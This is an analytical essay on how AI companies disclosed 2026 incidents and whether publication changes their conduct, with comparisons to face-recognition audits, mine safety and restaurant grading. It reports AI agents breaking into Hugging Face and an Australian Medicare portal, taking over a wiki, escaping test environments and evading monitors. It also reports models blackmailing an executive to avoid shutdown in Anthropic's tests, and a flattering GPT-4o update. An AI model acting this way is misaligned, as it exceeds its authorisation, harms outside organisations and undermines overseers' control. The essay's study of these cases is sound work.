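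The deadlines therefore apply to the cases in which outsiders have the least at stake. OpenAI aims to tell the public within a few weeks if a model hides a mistake from its user, but it has set no deadline for disclosing that a model broke into a hospital's server. It intends to publish an initial notice about complex cases "as soon as possible". It could have set a deadline for that notice and left the full report without one, since complex cases take longer to understand.

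The new limits are still much shorter than the delays under OpenAI's earlier practice of collecting several cases and publishing them together. OpenAI released six reports with the framework. It had discovered one of the cases on 9 August, one on 9 July and others on 25 May, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, so it published them 38, 69 and 114 days later. If the 12-day limit had run from the day of discovery, OpenAI would have published the May cases by the middle of June.

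### The cases of 2026

| Case | Event | Discovery by the company | Notice to victim or government | Publication | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's own investigation |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the prime minister | A review after the Hugging Face attack, then the government's announcement |
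| OpenAI and a German wiki | Spring | Unclear | Unclear | 4 September by researchers, 5 September by OpenAI | The researchers' report |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | Between 16 and 30 July | Unclear | 30 July | A review after the Hugging Face attack |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | August | It followed the Hugging Face disclosures |
| Google | May | Unclear | Unclear | September | Press reports |

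Hugging Face caught and stopped the July attack itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, and it had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch that day to ask about the attack, without realising that its own models had carried it out, according to the OpenAI timeline summarised in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

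According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. The attack began on 11 July, so OpenAI took eight days to detect it and one more day to tell Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report, gives roughly the right total, but a reader could easily take the headline to mean that OpenAI had known about the attack for ten days.

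That defence relies on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and the discovery came six days after that period ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI also had warning signs weeks before the breach. Those signs make its failure to detect the attack harder to excuse, though they don't show that it knew about the attack.

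The German wiki is a clearer case of a decision not to disclose. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a long-dormant site for software developers, and left roughly 17,000 posts. Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on a Friday in September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known and chosen to stay silent. OpenAI said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

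Less is known about the other companies. Anthropic found its three cases in a review prompted by the Hugging Face attack, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. The earliest was in April, so Anthropic took at least 11 weeks to detect it, but it told the public within two weeks of Hugging Face's announcement. Meta said in August that one of its models had hacked real systems during testing before release. Google confirmed its May case in September, at least three months after the event. Without discovery dates for Meta or Google, it is unclear whether they detected the incidents late or chose to wait before disclosing them.

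Most of these disclosures trace back to Hugging Face, whose staff noticed an intruder and published before they knew whose it was. OpenAI and Anthropic then searched their own logs and found cases that were weeks or months old. If Hugging Face had cleaned up its servers without publishing, the Medicare breach might still be unknown.

The table also makes delays look shorter than they are, because it can only include incidents that have already come out. Suppose a company has two incidents every month from January, and publishes one after a month and the other after a year. By the end of September, outsiders would have seen only the incidents published after a month, so they would conclude that the average delay is one month when it is actually six and a half.

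### The Medicare portal

The Australian government has released much more about its side of the Medicare case than OpenAI has about its own. On 23 November, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* set out the main events day by day.

On 18 June an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The website belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's national health insurance scheme, Medicare. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI has found no evidence that it reached patients' records. The government considers the incident low in impact.

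After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI started a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs, and found the breach during that review. Its security team had recorded the case by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia at 2.42am Australian time on 10 September.

| Period | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach (18 June) to OpenAI's record of it (12 August) | 55 |
| From that record to the email (10 September) | 29 |
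| Total | 84 |

Headlines gave the delay as 84 days, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. It was actually 83 days, because 18 June is the American date of the breach and 10 September is the Australian date of the email. Nearly two-thirds of the delay passed before OpenAI detected the breach. But OpenAI may have discovered it some time before 12 August, so it knew about the breach for at least 29 days before telling the agency.

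OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia staff checked once a day for cybersecurity tips from the public. The message described a "security vulnerability", explained what OpenAI's model had done and offered a briefing. Staff opened it almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline at six that evening. By then at least 34 days had passed since OpenAI recorded the flaw, 29 of them before it emailed the agency and five after. Anyone else who found the flaw in that time could have used it.

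The agency did not pass the news on quickly either. Its executives told advisers to Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, on 17 September, and the prime minister's office heard on 19 September. By then officials were worried about publicity. On 16 September OpenAI had published its six reports, which left out the Medicare case. Two days later a member of Gallagher's staff asked whether the breach fell under OpenAI's new deadlines. The agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to make nothing public "without mutual agreement".

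Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, 98 days after it happened. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government. He was right, although his own government also wanted a say over when the public heard. It had a decent reason, because its security team was still checking the logs to make sure the model had done only what OpenAI said it had done.

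Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, saying, "Our response here was not good enough" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). When the committee asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had thought of the breach as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

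His explanation fits the email, which reads like a researcher's report of somebody else's bug. It also fits the company's policy on reporting software flaws, which favors security mailboxes. But OpenAI was reporting a break-in by its own model, whereas a researcher who finds a bug has done nothing wrong. The explanation also covers only the choice of address. It can't account for the 29 days, because an email to a technical inbox takes minutes to write.

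Kwon came closer to explaining the wait when he said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", which suggests staff had held back until they knew more. He said the company now notifies those affected at once, even when it doesn't fully understand what happened, and that it had alerted New South Wales to a later hack within 48 hours. It also now monitors training runs in real time, which should help it detect incidents sooner. One prompt notice, given while a parliament was investigating the company, is limited evidence that OpenAI will consistently report incidents quickly.

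Anthropic also appeared at the hearing, where Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. The committee had no way to check this, since Anthropic holds the transcripts.

### When waiting is justified

Sam Altman conceded in September that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked". He said that it was trying to balance transparency against the need to understand a vast quantity of agent logs and work with the organisations affected. These difficulties are real because early publication, as with research papers, can spread a mistake or help attackers. The victim may also need time to check its own systems before the incident becomes public.

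But these reasons to delay publication are weak reasons against privately notifying the victim, the one who can fix the flaw. A mistaken warning would take up some of the recipient's staff time, but without a warning, a server may stay open for a month.

Contacting the victim early can also shorten the investigation. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials it had found during its inquiry. Hugging Face answered that it had already revoked them, which was how OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same attack. Hugging Face had half of the evidence, and a company that waits to contact the victim until it fully understands an incident may be delaying its access to the information that would explain it.

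How a company responds once somebody else publishes can help show whether its delay was careful or self-serving. OpenAI acknowledged the wiki episode within a day of the researchers' report, so it can't have needed more time to investigate. It had decided that the episode didn't qualify for disclosure. The Business Times reported that OpenAI acknowledged other incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after outsiders made them public.

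OpenAI had no published criteria for such cases when it chose not to disclose the wiki episode, and the people who judged the episode too minor to mention worked for the company it would embarrass. Their reason had some merit, since nobody would read the reports if OpenAI reported every unwanted post by every agent. The September framework supplies some criteria but still leaves the judgement to OpenAI, which says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators.

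### Tens of thousands of incidents

Two days after Albanese's announcement, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources in reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months. The headline called these "security incidents", but the article defined them more broadly, as cases in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These steps included escaping from test environments, hijacking websites, setting up message boards and trying to avoid monitors.

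The total includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and internal tests as well as real-world events. In some tests, staff were deliberately trying to make the model misbehave, so an incident meant the test had worked. Mills reported that the severity varied, that the incidents were comparable to those OpenAI had recently disclosed, and that most were not known to have caused real-world harm. The last point is weak assurance while the investigations continue, because the Medicare breach also caused no known trouble until someone searched the logs.

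Her sources said that many of the incidents had yet to become public, but she gave no number or proportion. Companies had individually described perhaps dozens of cases by then, which would leave nearly all of the total undisclosed. But this comparison depends on what counts as one incident, which the article doesn't define. The wiki takeover could count as one incident or as 17,000, one for each post, and OpenAI's leak of 53 ChatGPT users' images, which the company had confirmed that week, could count as one or 53. If the companies logged every action separately, a handful of episodes could account for much of the total.

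A rate would be more informative than a total. Twenty thousand incidents would be 4 per cent of 500,000 test runs, but only one in 100,000 of the two billion runs that a review like OpenAI's might cover. Anthropic publishes some rates. In the system card for Opus 5.5, it reported that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs of one test, designed so that escaping was the only way to complete the task. That figure can't be applied to ordinary use, but readers know what Anthropic counted and in which runs. OpenAI warned that its six reports didn't show how often its models misbehave, and Mills's sources gave a total without saying how many runs it came from.

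## Whether publication has changed what AI companies do

Companies often behave differently after bad news about them comes out. They also change because their engineers find a better method, a customer complains or a rival acts first, so a list of changes that followed publications is weak evidence that publication caused them.

### What would count as evidence

Evidence that publication changed a company's conduct should pass three tests. First, the conduct has to change after publication, measured the same way before and after. Second, companies that the publication did not expose should have changed less over the same period. Third, there should be some reason to think the company wouldn't have changed anyway, for example because it had known about the problem for a year and done nothing.

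A hypothetical example shows why it matters to compare companies named in a report with those left out. A report finds that company A's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 30 per cent of trials, and a year later the rate is 10 per cent. Company B, which the report did not name, went from 30 to 22 per cent in the same year because everyone's methods were improving. Publication would then account for about 12 points of A's 20-point drop. If A's engineers had already scheduled a repair before the report, publication's effect would be smaller, perhaps only bringing the repair forward by a few months.

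Evidence is strong if it passes all three tests, moderate if it passes two, and weak if it passes only one. Measuring a company's response from the date of publication is also slightly misleading, because the company may act earlier. Meta removed the worst passages from its chatbot rules after Reuters sent questions but before the story came out.

A company can also change its practices because of the finding itself, which staff may act on before anyone outside hears of it, or because of public anger, which can arise without any report if users see the fault themselves. The cause matters for policy because requiring companies to run more tests would make sense if findings are enough to prompt change, but more testing alone won't help much if companies act only when outsiders can read the results.

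### Gender Shades

The best-designed early case concerns software that predicts a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. They used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin type. All three products had their highest error rates on darker-skinned women, while their error rates for lighter-skinned men never exceeded 0.8 per cent.

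The companies received the results privately on 19 December 2017, and the New York Times reported them with the companies' names on 9 February 2018. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the three products and added two companies that the first study had not named, Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Company | Named in the first study? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, spring 2017 | Same, August 2018 |
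|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% |

This passes the first test easily. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and either might have been improving just as fast from a worse start. That is hard to believe of Amazon. IBM improved the least of the three named companies, by 17.7 percentage points. To match that, Amazon would have needed a starting error rate of about 49 per cent, roughly what tossing a coin would produce. Kairos would have needed to start at about 40 per cent, which is worse than any of the named companies but not impossible. So the evidence passes the second test fairly well for Amazon and less clearly for Kairos.

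The third test is the most difficult. According to Business Standard's *Facial recognition is accurate but only if you are a white man* (2018), a reprint of the New York Times article, IBM told Buolamwini that it had been steadily improving its software and would release a better version that month, and Microsoft said it had "already taken steps". IBM released the new version 66 days after the private notice and two weeks after the newspaper named the company. Two weeks is very little time to rebuild a commercial product, so IBM must have started earlier, either on its own initiative or because it had received the results and knew they would be published. Microsoft and Megvii took about six months.

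There are still decent reasons to credit the study. IBM and Microsoft both cited it when they announced their updates. Before it, none of the three companies had published accuracy figures on standard gender tests in their product documentation. The improvement was also largest for the group the study had singled out, though partly because the software already made hardly any errors on lighter-skinned men. Biometric Update reported in *Microsoft retrains facial recognition AI to better recognize gender across skin tones* that Microsoft had expanded and revised its training data, as one would expect if the study had shown the company what the data lacked.

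The evidence is therefore moderate to strong, and better than for anything that AI companies have published about themselves. But the case is unusual in several ways. Outsiders ran the test (though Gebru worked at Microsoft's research arm at the time), so the companies couldn't choose which results to release. The study named competitors side by side, so a company that did nothing would have looked worse once the others improved. The fault also had a known remedy that made the product better for paying customers, so the companies didn't have to give up a profitable feature to fix it.

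Having an outsider repeat the test also gave the public a very different result. IBM announced nearly a tenfold improvement for darker-skinned women, with an error rate of 3.5 per cent in its own version of the test, but it had counted only answers to which the software assigned at least 99 per cent confidence. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer and found that the error rate had roughly halved.

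### What researchers found after 2018

The improvements were narrow. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology studied 189 face recognition algorithms, including software that decides whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. This doesn't contradict the earlier repairs, which were to software that guesses gender, but it suggests that companies had fixed what the audit measured and not the wider problem.

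*Two-Face* (2021), another audit of commercial systems, reviewed the follow-up studies and concluded that the disparities had persisted, with results varying over time. It recommended regular third-party audits, which seems right because a company can improve for one test and slip back later. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites the 2019 follow-up as evidence that public audits can prompt changes, and examines gender and skin-tone bias in newer products, namely image generators from Google and OpenAI.

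A larger change came in June 2020, when IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to American police. *Two-Face* counts IBM's exit among the positive effects of the audits. Campaigners had used the audits, and shareholders cited Gender Shades in a letter urging Amazon to stop selling face recognition to police. But the three companies acted within weeks of the killing of George Floyd, during nationwide protests, and more than two years after Gender Shades came out. The audits probably gave the companies and their critics an argument that the protests made urgent, so these decisions are weak evidence for the effect of publication alone.

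### Promises made to the White House

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight public commitments about AI, including testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. Apple joined in 2024. The hope was similar to the one behind publishing research findings, since companies should find it embarrassing to break public promises.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies on each indicator, agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13.

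The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 in another, but only the lower figure fits their other results. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and none of the other five got more than two of the three points available, so the average can't be above 21 per cent. The next lowest score was 34 per cent, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

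A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. They used only what the companies had deliberately published by the end of 2024, and excluded press reports and leaks. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it, and it might have a good reason not to, since a detailed description of its defences could help an attacker. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Scores can also be too high. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the same company's other conduct contradicted it, and they gave full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio to companies whose models produced neither.

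The scores measure how much of each promise a company had documented. They can't show that the promise changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before 2023 or scored similar companies that hadn't signed. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed two months later, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already suited the commitments better. The third test is also hard to pass. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, one of the indicators, but any company with a product to sell would have done that without being asked.

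By these tests, the study offers no real evidence that the commitments changed conduct, though it doesn't show that they failed either. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the scheme, in which companies made public promises to a government that set up no way to check them. They propose that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did for each part of it and what they would not otherwise have done. Companies would still be reporting on themselves, but readers would have specific claims to check. Changes in the Foundation Model Transparency Index are also hard to attribute to company conduct, because its averages rose and fell partly due to changes in its methods.

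### Misuse detection after Clio

Company research can affect practice more directly, because the people who find a problem work at the same company as the people who can fix it. The clearest example is Clio, a tool Anthropic uses to study conversations in bulk. In late September 2024, staff used it to identify a network of accounts producing search-engine spam. They referred the network to the trust and safety team, which investigated and removed it, according to Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*. Anthropic published its account of Clio on 12 December, more than two months later.

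Clio also revealed mistakes in the classifiers, the automated filters that flag harmful conversations. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) reported that the filters sometimes missed prohibited content when a user asked for a translation. They also flagged harmless conversations, including those of job seekers asking for advice on their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing combat. The trust and safety team refined the classifiers after learning about the game players. By March 2025, investigators were using Clio to look into malicious use of Claude, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025).

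Anthropic had not known about the spam network before this finding, and it acted before the public could have applied any pressure. This is good evidence that the research was useful, but almost no evidence that publishing it was. Index.vn's *Anthropic's nine-member AI safety team tasked with guarding against risks*, a second-hand summary of The Verge's profile, adds that the company then upgraded its detection of coordinated abuse. It gives no date for the upgrade, which could have come before or after December.

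Publication may still have helped in two less direct ways. First, other companies could copy the method. Anthropic's researchers told Platformer that they hoped for this, and they published the cost of running Clio, $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, to help people at other companies propose the idea. Evidence of this effect would have to come from a rival that adopted the method and credited Anthropic. Second, publication may have helped with recruitment. Brundage gave the freedom to publish as one of his reasons for leaving OpenAI, and a company that never let its researchers publish might not have attracted the people who built Clio.

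### Training after the blackmail tests

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic published tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail. In the best-known scenario, a model handling email for an invented company read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Anthropic ran the tests on 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4, its own most capable model at the time, threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs. Models from Google and OpenAI did so at similar or somewhat lower rates.

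Anthropic then changed its training, and by its own account later models stopped blackmailing people in this scenario. The change followed publication, so the case passes the first test. It fails the third because Anthropic would very probably have changed the training even if the results had stayed internal. Anthropic designed the scenario and knew the result before anyone else did, and it had a strong commercial reason to fix the problem because it wants businesses to let its models handle their email.

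Publication made the problem harder to neglect. After headlines around the world about a blackmailing chatbot, anyone reading the next system card would look for the new blackmail figure. The study also named competitors, as Gender Shades had, so outsiders can compare how each developer responded. But everyone in the industry heard about the results, so there is no comparison group of developers who didn't.

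Once a test is famous, descriptions of it end up in the text that later models learn from, so a model may behave well because it recognises the scenario. Anthropic has itself warned about models noticing tests. A fall from 96 per cent to zero on the original scenario is therefore weaker evidence of changed behaviour than the same fall on a new, unpublished scenario, and the case is weak evidence that publication had an effect.

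### OpenAI's release process after the flattery update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. The updated model praised bad business plans and endorsed users' harmful impulses. People posted examples online, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. On 2 May, it published a review of what had gone wrong.

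The review is unusual because it disclosed some of OpenAI's internal deliberation. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured flattery, so the testers had no test results to support their impression. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the positive results, a decision it admitted was wrong.

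OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was an impression rather than a score. It also promised to test for flattery before release, give more weight to hands-on checks, let some users try updates early, and announce even small changes to the model.

In this case, testers noticed something before the release, but OpenAI went ahead anyway. Earlier published research hadn't prevented the release either. Researchers led by Anthropic had published a study in 2023 that found flattery in five chatbots, including two of OpenAI's, and a year and a half later OpenAI still had no release test for it. Because users could see the fault on their own screens, they could complain publicly, and their anger led OpenAI to withdraw the update. OpenAI's review can't have caused the withdrawal because it came afterward.

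The review may have influenced what OpenAI did next. OpenAI used it to make public promises based on lessons that could have stayed in an internal memo. Readers can check that the company kept at least one of them, because the system card for GPT-5, released that August, included test results for flattery. Outsiders cannot tell whether a tester's unease can now stop a launch without seeing the company's internal records.

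The company's conduct changed after publication, and its earlier inaction suggests that it needed pressure to act. But the pressure came mainly from users, and there is no comparison with a company that had the same problem without the embarrassment. The case is therefore moderate evidence that exposure changes conduct, and weak evidence that a company's own publications do. It also offers little reassurance about faults that no user could have seen, such as those Anthropic found with Clio, because the flattery was visible to millions of people.

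### Pledges that companies withdrew

Publishing a safety promise did not hold Anthropic to it. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, the company promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

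There is a serious argument for the change, which is that if one careful company stops and the others don't, the careless ones take the lead and the world may be no safer. But the new version exempts the situation in which the pledge mattered most, when Anthropic was level with its rivals and the pressure to continue was strongest. Anyone who had relied on the pledge to restrain the company was mistaken about how long it would last.

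The same revision committed Anthropic to publishing more, including the risk reports. The company became more transparent about its reasoning while binding itself less, so the two should not be treated as the same thing. Publication clearly made the reversal visible to everyone, and critics compared the old and new versions. If the pledge had existed only in an internal memo, Anthropic could have dropped it without outsiders noticing, but the company was willing to drop it in public.

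Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July index criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for "moving the goalposts" as Anthropic had, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, also pointed to military work, which several companies once broadly prohibited and now pursue.

Tegmark nevertheless told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He noted that more than half of the companies had answered the latest one, whereas few had shown interest at first. The increase shows that some companies now care enough about their grade to answer the survey. But Tegmark runs the index, so he has an obvious interest in its being influential, and he gave no example of a decision that it had changed. All four companies that the reviewers criticised for weakening their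 pledges had answered the survey. On this evidence, grades have more effect on companies' willingness to report information than on their willingness to make sacrifices.

Another way for a company to respond to a bad published grade is to dispute the standard. Mistral, which got a failing grade and did not answer, argued that the index penalises companies that release their models for anyone to inspect and modify.

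### The pauses of 2026

A few months after this retreat, OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results) for two weeks. The pause covered training intended to prepare its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

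OpenAI went further in September, when it said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

These decisions are better evidence that OpenAI took the problem seriously than another policy document would be, because they were costly. Delaying a flagship model loses sales and gives competitors time to catch up, and a company that cared only about its image could have chosen something cheaper. However, the cost doesn't show what made the company act.

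The pauses all followed a summer of embarrassing disclosures, but no published finding about GPT-6.1 preceded OpenAI's decision to withhold it. OpenAI's own tests found a fault in the model, and the public learned of the tests only when the newspaper reported the decision. The test result may have been enough by itself, or OpenAI may have feared what would happen if it released a model with a known fault so soon after the Hugging Face attack. In the second case, earlier publicity contributed to the decision, but only alongside the test result.

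Accounts of the broad September pause differ about the cause. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, traced it to the model that set off an internal alert on 20 September by contacting an outside chatbot during training. The Associated Press linked it to the summer's incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. If the Associated Press is right, the pause was a response to incidents that OpenAI had only just disclosed, and the fear of a government response could have mattered as much as the publicity.

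What happened in August is no easier to explain. OpenAI had discovered in July that its agents had attacked another company, which would be a reason to stop even if nobody else ever found out. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and paused internal work on the model that didn't meet its strengthened controls. Its own safety framework therefore gave it another reason to stop. The Federal Trade Commission had begun looking into AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Axios reported, and some employees were urging their executives to slow down. All of this happened within a few weeks, so outsiders can't work out how much each cause contributed, and the executives may not know either.

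There is also no good comparison group. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged incidents, so no similar large developer went through the same months without exposure. xAI disclosed no such break-in, but it is a weak comparison because it differs from the others in many ways, including its poor record in the safety rankings. It released a new version of its Grok model on 12 August, but the exposed companies kept releasing models too. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than a week after its largest training run resumed.

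OpenAI's August and September pauses are therefore weak evidence that publication changes what companies do, and the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 doesn't clearly pass even the first test. The pauses also show that the wording of a pledge predicts little about what a company will do. Anthropic stopped some of its training six months after dropping its promise to pause, although it stopped much less than the old promise would have covered.

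Anthropic's pause is the change most likely to have depended on publication. The company found its own three break-ins in a search prompted by Hugging Face's announcement, after missing the earliest for at least 11 weeks. There is therefore some reason to think it would have continued the same tests and training for longer if the attack on Hugging Face had stayed private. The evidence is moderate, because the pause followed the announcement and the company had shown no sign of planning one before. But the announcement only led Anthropic to search, and it had no reason to stop until it found something in its own logs.

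## What forced disclosure changed in other industries

Nobody can say how much publicity contributed to the AI pauses of 2026, because every comparable developer went through the same summer of disclosures. The effects of disclosure are easier to study in older industries. Governments required some mine owners and restaurants, but not others, to disclose safety information from a known date, so economists can compare how the two groups changed. AI disclosure laws are still too new, and the leading developers too few, for such a comparison.

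### Safety records in mining companies' reports

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Jay Rockefeller, one of the state's senators, responded by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about financial reform. The section requires mine owners registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to list serious safety citations in their quarterly and annual reports. When an inspector finds an imminent danger, the US companies among them must also file a notice within four business days.

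The Mine Safety and Health Administration, which inspects the mines, had already been posting the same records on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) could therefore test whether it matters where information appears. It compared 2,726 mines belonging to SEC-registered companies with 23,533 mines whose owners were exempt, using data from 2002 to 2013.

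After the rule took effect, citations per hour of inspection fell by 11 per cent at the covered mines relative to the exempt ones, and injuries fell by 13 per cent. The injury count included only cases in which a worker died, suffered a permanent disability or missed at least a week of work, because minor injuries often go unreported. At the covered mines' average injury rate, the fall amounts to about one such injury fewer each year for every 500 full-time workers. The improvement had a cost. Covered coal mines produced about 7 per cent less coal per hour worked, which Christensen and colleagues put at 0.9 per cent of revenue. (All these figures come from the working paper. The journal version is *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017).)

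SEC-registered and private companies responded alike to a 2006 mine safety law that also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine, so the disaster itself probably didn't frighten SEC-registered companies more than private ones. Minor citations, which companies didn't have to report, fell along with serious ones. This suggests that inspectors weren't going easier on mines whose serious citations had to appear in their owners' financial reports, since they would probably have done that by downgrading serious citations to minor ones. This is stronger evidence than anything available for AI companies, especially since the same records had already been online for a decade.

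Repeating public information in financial reports could matter because the original records were hard to use. The average company in the study owned about 24 mines, often through subsidiaries, so an outsider had to work out which mines belonged to it and add up their records. A financial report contains the combined figures and reaches investors and journalists who would never visit the inspectors' website. Senior executives also have to certify the report, so they can't easily claim later that they didn't know about the citations.

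Investors seem to have responded to the new disclosures. Before the rule, share prices hardly moved when an imminent-danger order appeared on the website. Once companies also had to file a notice, prices fell by an average of 0.7 per cent over five days. This part of the evidence is weaker, because the difference between the two periods is only marginally significant and about three-quarters of the companies never filed a notice.

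### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later Los Angeles County voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grades in the window, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. A score of at least 90 out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Cities within the county could choose whether to require the display.

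Jin and Leslie reported in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that hygiene scores rose by 5.3 per cent where restaurants had to display their grades. Revenue, which had not responded to hygiene before, rose by 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A and fell by 1 per cent at those with a C. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 per cent. Scores could have risen because kitchens got cleaner or because inspectors became more lenient, but Jin and Leslie pointed to the fall in illness as evidence that the kitchens had improved.

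The illness finding became very influential. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, later adopted restaurant grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials or commentators had cited it in 61 per cent of the policy debates they identified. They had believed it themselves, and were designing a trial of grades in Seattle when they noticed how erratic hospital admissions were. They then collected a much longer run of data, including the number of salmonella cases per 100,000 people:

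| Year | Los Angeles County (grades from January 1998) | Orange County (no grades) |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

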